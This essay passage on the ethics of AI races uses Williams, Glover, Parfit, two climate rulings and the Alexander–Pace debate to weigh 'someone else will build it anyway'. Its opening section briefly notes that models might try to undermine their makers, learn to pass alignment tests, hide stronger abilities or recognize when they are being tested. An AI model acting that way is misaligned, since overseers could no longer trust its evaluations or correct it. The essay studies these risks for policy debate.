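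Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can yet reliably measure the risk of losing control of an AI. No settled method shows whether a model might try to undermine its makers, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training has taught the model to do well on such tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limits, including that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, or recognize more often that they are being tested, than the company believes. So the risk estimate a government receives is largely a judgment by experts with a stake in the result. It could be too high, but several of the known problems would make it too low.

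### Builders who are already alarmed

Some builders give high estimates of the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. A year earlier Amodei had put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, and in 2024 Elon Musk gave a figure of 10% or 20% for the end of humanity. In the survey of AI researchers described earlier, the average answer was 15–20%, according to Smith, and the median was much lower. Amodei and Musk are racing to build AI even though they are at least as worried about it as the typical researcher.

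Builders who race even though they don't think AI is safe must believe that stopping would achieve little, or value what they hope to gain enough to accept the danger. Correcting their estimate of the chance of an accident would not change their minds.

An executive who puts the whole industry's risk at 25% may still be optimistic about their own company, believing that nearly all of that risk comes from competitors. Amodei argued against this way of thinking after the Hugging Face attack, when he urged every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Hubinger thought his own employer, Anthropic, was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Coxon adds that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If so, politicians are hearing lower estimates than the builders actually hold.

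Leaders can also hear bad news and change a decision because of it. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, as Reuters reported at the time. Unlike NASA's managers, who had explained away a warning from their own equipment, OpenAI acted on a warning and gave up a product launch. The delay was short, since a successor came out in November, and the tests could have missed some faults. The decision is still good evidence that a company in a race will sometimes believe its own safety team.

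Researchers can also overestimate the danger of their own work. In 1974 American biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, partly because they feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. They resumed under strict guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in February 1975. The biologists lost little by being careful, but the epidemics they feared never came, and the government relaxed its rules within a few years.

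Selection can produce excessive fear as well as excessive confidence. In the example with five developers, the highest estimate averages about 21%, which is six points too high. If any one developer could veto the project, the highest estimate would decide the matter, and the group would reject some systems worth building. People who resign in protest or start campaigns also probably have higher estimates than their colleagues. An official who hears 5% from a company that wants to launch and 50% from someone who has just quit should be wary of both figures.

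### When the comparison is wrong

Underestimating risk does the most harm when a state underestimates only one of the two risks it is comparing. In the first-finisher example, with believed risks of 10% and 20% and a 70% chance of finishing first, racing appears to lower the total risk by seven points. If the state has underestimated both risks by the same proportion, and the real figures are 18% and 36%, racing lowers the total by almost 13 points. A government that was too optimistic about AI in general would therefore understate its own case for staying ahead.

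Suppose instead that both programs actually carry an 18% risk, so the state has underestimated the risk of its own program and slightly overestimated that of its rival's. The table shows the earlier results recalculated with these risks. As before, d is how bad a safe defeat would be compared with a catastrophe.

| | Believed risks: 10% and 20% | Real risks: 18% and 18% |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of racing on total risk, first-finisher model | 7 points lower | No change |
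| Risk the state's program adds, independent-programs model | 8 points | 15 points |
| Chance of stopping the rival that restraint needs, first-finisher model, d = 0 | 35% | 0% |
| The same, d = 0.5 | 58% | 49% |

The safety gain from winning has disappeared, so any race pressure would make racing the more dangerous choice. A state that fears defeat may still want to race, but it can no longer claim to be protecting the world from a careless rival. Most of this loss comes from the state underestimating its own risk. If the rival's risk really is 20% and only the state's own figure rises to 18%, the gain from racing drops from seven percentage points to less than one and a half.

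Weinstein's second study suggests a simple check. Before telling a president that American laboratories are safer, analysts could list the precautions that American and Chinese laboratories take, in equal detail, and ask someone with no stake in the answer to compare the lists. If officials in Beijing make the same comparison and each government concludes that its own program is safer, at least one of them will be wrong.

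## Whether a state should count only the difference it makes

Even a government that accurately judged the risks of its own program and its rival's might find that its own adds almost nothing to the total. Under the inevitability argument, that is a reason to carry on. Philosophers have debated the same excuse for half a century, and judges have ruled on it in climate cases.

### A chemist and his keener rival

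In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist called George, who has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that if George refuses, the laboratory's work will continue anyway, and the job will go to a man with no scruples who would push the research along faster.

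If only results matter, George should take the job, but Williams thought that was the wrong answer. He rejected what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. He argued that each person has a special responsibility for their own actions, and that someone who gives up their deepest convictions whenever another person's plans change which choice has the best results has lost their integrity.

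Williams didn't think this settled every case. His other example is Jim, a traveler who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. He left open why the two cases differ, but wondered whether it matters that the people Jim could save are standing in front of him.

Integrity is an awkward ideal for a state. George mostly risks his own career and his family's comfort, while a president who refuses to build a weapon risks the safety of millions of people who may not share the president's scruples. Williams's argument therefore fits the researchers who have resigned from AI companies better than the governments that regulate those companies.

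The case for George taking the job also depends on the good he would do by working on the weapons with less enthusiasm than the other man. A state that is racing to win can't make this argument, because it has to build at least as fast as its rival. It can still claim that it would be more careful.

### Harm in small pieces

Jonathan Glover examined several such excuses in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He conceded that "if I don't do it, someone else will" is very hard to fault if consequences are what matter. But he thought many actions that seem to make no difference make a small one.

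In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred baked beans. Each bandit takes one villager's plate. The next week, each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013) quotes the passage, in which the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" because nobody can notice the loss of one bean. But the villagers are as hungry as they were the first time. Glover concluded that each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one person's lunch.

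He also described what he called a size illusion, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains with the example of famine relief. A donor correctly notices that one gift won't end the famine, then wrongly concludes that it won't help anybody. A minister could make the same mistake about a program that adds one percentage point to a much larger global risk. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that point amounts to about 80 million expected deaths.

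Some actions make no difference, such as an extra vote for a candidate who has already won. Glover accepted that an action with no effects, direct or indirect, isn't wrong. A state's AI program might also make no difference, apart from the timing, if it could fail only through a flaw that was certain to ruin the rival's program too.

Derek Parfit disagreed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say the man would have died anyway. If each is judged only by the difference they made, neither has done anything wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it harms nobody by itself. The people who together cause the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently, which leaves out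 bystanders.

Something similar happens when two states each report only their marginal contribution. The table shows the results in percentage points, assuming that each program carries a 10% risk.

| How the two risks combine | Total risk if both race | Risk removed if one stops | Risk removed if both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent programs | 19 | 9 | 19 |
| Half of the fatal flaws in common | 15 | 5 | 15 |
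| All fatal flaws in common, or only the first system counts | 10 | 0 | 10 |

With independent programs, the two marginal contributions add up to 18 points, so they account for nearly all of the risk. In the last row, they add up to zero and account for none of it. Each government can then truthfully report that its program adds nothing, even though the world faces a 10% chance of ruin that would disappear if both stopped.

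The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing such totals in 1953. His method averages what each member of a group adds over every order in which the members could have joined. Here, the first program would add ten points, and the second would add whatever one state could remove by stopping. Each state's share is the average of these two amounts, which is 9.5, 7.5 or 5 points depending on the row, and the two states' shares always add up to the total.

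Shares like these are reasonable for assigning blame, but Parfit warned against using them to decide what to do. In another of his examples, it takes four people to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth person is ready to step in. One of the four could leave and save ten people elsewhere. Counting shares favors staying, since each rescuer's share of the mine rescue is 25 lives. But the miners will survive either way, and the ten others will die unless the rescuer goes. The rescuer should judge by the difference one person makes, and so should leave.

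Parfit's two examples are compatible. When the rescuer leaves, the group does as well as it can. The two gunmen together could have done much better, and each helped prevent that. Two racing states that would both be safer under mutual restraint are more like the gunmen.

### When each does its best and both do worse

Parfit also showed that a policy can be rational for each person who follows it but worse for all of them. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Parfit found that ordinary moral duties can produce it, as well as the selfishness people usually blame. Two parents who can't communicate might each have to choose between saving their own child from a harm and saving the other's child from a greater harm. If both put their own child first, as most people think parents should, both children suffer the greater harm.

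Governments have a comparable duty to their own citizens. An American president and a Chinese leader may each race to protect their own people from domination by the other country. If losing control of AI would be worse than domination by either country, two conscientious leaders who are neither greedy nor indifferent to foreigners could expose both populations to the greater harm while protecting them from the lesser one.

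Parfit thought that in such cases people should revise their duties so that each parent does what is best for all the children if enough others will do the same. That condition is difficult for states because neither government can easily tell what the other will do.

Williams noticed a related problem in 1973. People who judge only by results must take the least bad action that will prevent something worse. An opponent who knows this can force them to respond by raising the stakes. Both sides may see that this is leading to disaster, but at each step backing down looks like an unjustified risk. Williams thought that avoiding this required a disposition to hold back that didn't come from calculating results. A state with such a disposition can still lose to a rival without one. States in a trust dilemma need it less, because a calculating state will hold back once it expects its rival to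 do the same.

### What two courts said about emissions

In a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order requiring the Dutch state to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The country produced 0.42% of the world's emissions in 2010, while the United States produced about 13% and China 22%, according to the University of Victoria's *Urgenda Foundation v. State of the Netherlands*. The state argued that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on global temperatures and that the Netherlands couldn't solve the problem alone.

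The court rejected the excuses that a country's share of emissions is small and that other countries aren't doing their part. It relied partly on the principle that countries must not harm one another. It cited legal commentary that gives the example of several states polluting the same river, each of which is responsible for its own conduct. The judges also reasoned that accepting these excuses would let any country escape its responsibility by pointing at the others, and that rejecting them gave the best chance that every country would contribute. They added that "no reduction is negligible", because the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming becomes dangerous and every cut leaves more room.

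The river example is close to Parfit's reasoning, and it applies to AI regardless of the odds of stopping a rival. The argument about the remaining carbon budget concerns marginal contribution, and it works because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet regardless of what anyone else emits. AI risk is similar if each program can cause a catastrophe by itself, but not if only the first system counts.

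The ruling's limits also matter for a comparison with AI. The Dutch state accepted that climate change was dangerous and that it had to help reduce emissions. The judges found broad international agreement that developed countries should cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020, and they ordered only the 25% minimum. They said that dividing up the effort is normally a political matter, that courts should step in only in clear-cut cases, and that human rights law can't impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. No comparable international agreement sets how much AI risk a country may create. The court ordered only a reduction in emissions, so its decision is a better precedent for safety rules than for shutting down an industry.

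An Australian judge dealt more directly with the claim that somebody else would cause the harm anyway. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), Chief Judge Brian Preston of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court refused permission for a mine that would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years. The company's expert had argued that refusal wouldn't reduce emissions, because investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia if Australia didn't meet the demand.

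Preston found no evidence that this would happen. Other countries might follow Australia's lead and refuse new mines, and whether other coal replaced the lost supply would depend on prices. He cited a 2017 decision in which an American appeals court called a similar assumption irrational because it contradicted supply and demand. He also reasoned that a mine's unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical mine somewhere else might have the same impact.

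This precedent is weaker than it may sound. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, explains that Preston was deciding a planning appeal on its merits, while the judges in many leading climate cases were reviewing whether an official decision was lawful. Preston would have refused the mine anyway because of its effects on the valley and its residents, and climate change was a further reason. Other Australian courts had accepted the substitution argument in earlier coal cases. Thomas, Smith and colleagues (2019) report in *Does latest NSW Land and Environment Court decision dampen interest* that another challenge to a coal mine in the state failed within weeks.

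Preston's factual objections have less force against the inevitability argument, because Chinese developers already exist and are only months behind. His point about supply still partly applies, since slower American progress would give those developers less to copy. Only his objection to the logic could apply to a rival who was certain to go ahead, but he made it about a rival mine that might never open.

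### The case against clean hands

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can accept nearly everything in the bean example and still reject Parfit's conclusion about the gunmen. On this view, small and indirect effects count, but a state's restraint helps nobody if it changes nothing, and does harm if it leaves the technology to someone worse. Calling the restraint principled doesn't help the people who bear the result, and Williams himself said that the captives have no interest in Jim's integrity.

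High stakes can make this answer very hard to reject. In the earlier first-finisher example, a careful state lowers the total risk from 20% to 13% by racing against a careless rival. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction prevents more than 500 million expected deaths. A government that accepted those deaths to stay out of the race would be valuing its own innocence very highly. Decker makes a milder version of this argument against a pause by the leading companies.

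This answer is only as reliable as the forecast it depends on. A consequentialist who found that restraint had a good chance of spreading would have to support restraint, by the same reasoning that favored racing in the example.

Glover also warned that if people believe wrongdoing is fine when it makes no difference, they will find bad reasons for thinking that their own wrongdoing makes none. He considered the possibility that the principle is true but most people are better off not knowing it. A democratic government can hardly rely on the principle and keep it from the public, because it has to defend its AI policy openly, and officials in rival countries can then use the same defense.

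### Ukraine, Mexico and the doomsday device

These old disagreements returned in late 2026, when Vitalik answered Scott Alexander's case for keeping careful developers in front. Vitalik appealed to a principle from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. The principle builds on the Golden Rule and Kant. Alexander had praised logical debate because, in good conditions, it favors whoever is right, whereas violence works equally well for anybody. Vitalik thinks racing fails this test, since people on every side can believe they are the good guys.

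Glover doubted the question "what if everyone did that?" because the answer depends on how one describes the action. If the action is "building dangerous AI", it would plainly be bad for everyone to do it. But Alexander could describe it as "building dangerous AI to stay ahead of someone who really is less careful", which only one side in a two-sided race can do. Governments act on what they believe, though, and both sides could believe they are the more careful one, so a rule that lets such states race could send both racing. Vitalik's objection is therefore strong against racing as a general policy, but it doesn't show that a state would be mistaken to race if it really were the more careful one.

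Alexander replied that he had never opposed bargaining. In the passage Pace quotes, he says that when bargaining fails, the next step should not be to pressure the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender, its soldiers to desert or good arms manufacturers to stop supplying it. He would like every country to sign a disarmament treaty, but he doesn't think any country should give up all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also compares taking part in the race to voting for the less bad American party and to staying on Twitter so that bad people don't dominate it. He admits none of the analogies is perfect.

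Ukraine's history combines his two military examples. In the 1990s Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in return for security assurances from Russia and others, and Russia invaded anyway. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, but its experience is a fair warning about relying on a rival's promises.

The Ukraine analogy leaves out the danger that a state's own AI program creates. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't carry a 10% chance of killing everyone in Ukraine and Russia. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, because a nuclear accident could start a war. But a country can deter an attack with missiles it never launches, while a state that wants to win an AI race has to finish the dangerous system and probably use it. Surrender is also permanent, whereas the pause Irving proposes is conditional, so a better comparison would be a ceasefire that ends if the other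 side keeps firing.

Pace offers counter-analogies that restore the danger. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and another group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. Badistan is secretly building enough of them to threaten everyone and seize power, so Thirdistan races to make the same threat first. Pace asks whether a government that had disrupted the cartels or Badistan should then reward the rival that raced against them or punish it as well.

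Most people would presumably want to stop both, but that is easier in these two examples than it is for a state in an AI race. Pace supposes that someone has already dealt with the worse party, but Alexander is asking what to do while it is still racing. Pace also gives his reader a government's power to punish, which no authority has over both the United States and China.

His last example avoids the first problem. An AI safety company learns that a competitor is building a doomsday device and starts building one too, arguing that its people are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies. Being "slightly smarter about safety" is a ridiculous reason to build the device if it is almost certain to kill everyone, but a much better one if careful engineers could cut the risk from 20% to 10%.

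Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the risk. Alexander's military analogies suit someone who thinks a careful builder's program is fairly safe and defeat would be terrible, while Pace's suit someone who thinks the program is the main threat. Mowshowitz says people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone, which puts the burden of proof on the builder whatever the exact risk is.

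### Responsible for a risk it can't remove alone

Parfit's argument gives good reason to think that two states that race into a catastrophe would share responsibility for it, even if neither could have prevented it alone, because each would belong to the smallest group that could have. A government can't avoid that responsibility by showing that its marginal contribution was small, just as one gunman can't avoid it by blaming the other.

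This doesn't make racing irrational. Parfit thought the prisoner's dilemma doesn't refute the view that people should do what is best for themselves, because that view is meant to guide individuals, not groups. He thought morality was different because people are supposed to be able to follow it together. A state that knows its rival won't stop still has to choose between racing and staying out, and it can't work out which is better from its share of the blame for the overall situation. A government that cares about its responsibility for its own sake might choose differently, but it would do so because its values had changed, not because it had corrected its forecast.

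Shared responsibility affects what a racing state owes to other people. A rival's determination to keep racing may excuse a state from stopping alone, but not from trying to arrange for both to stop, because the two could have stopped together. A global catastrophe would also kill Brazilians and Kenyans, whose governments are not running frontier programs and had no part in the decision. If an American president tells them that the United States had to race because China wouldn't stop, they can reasonably ask what the United States offered China first.
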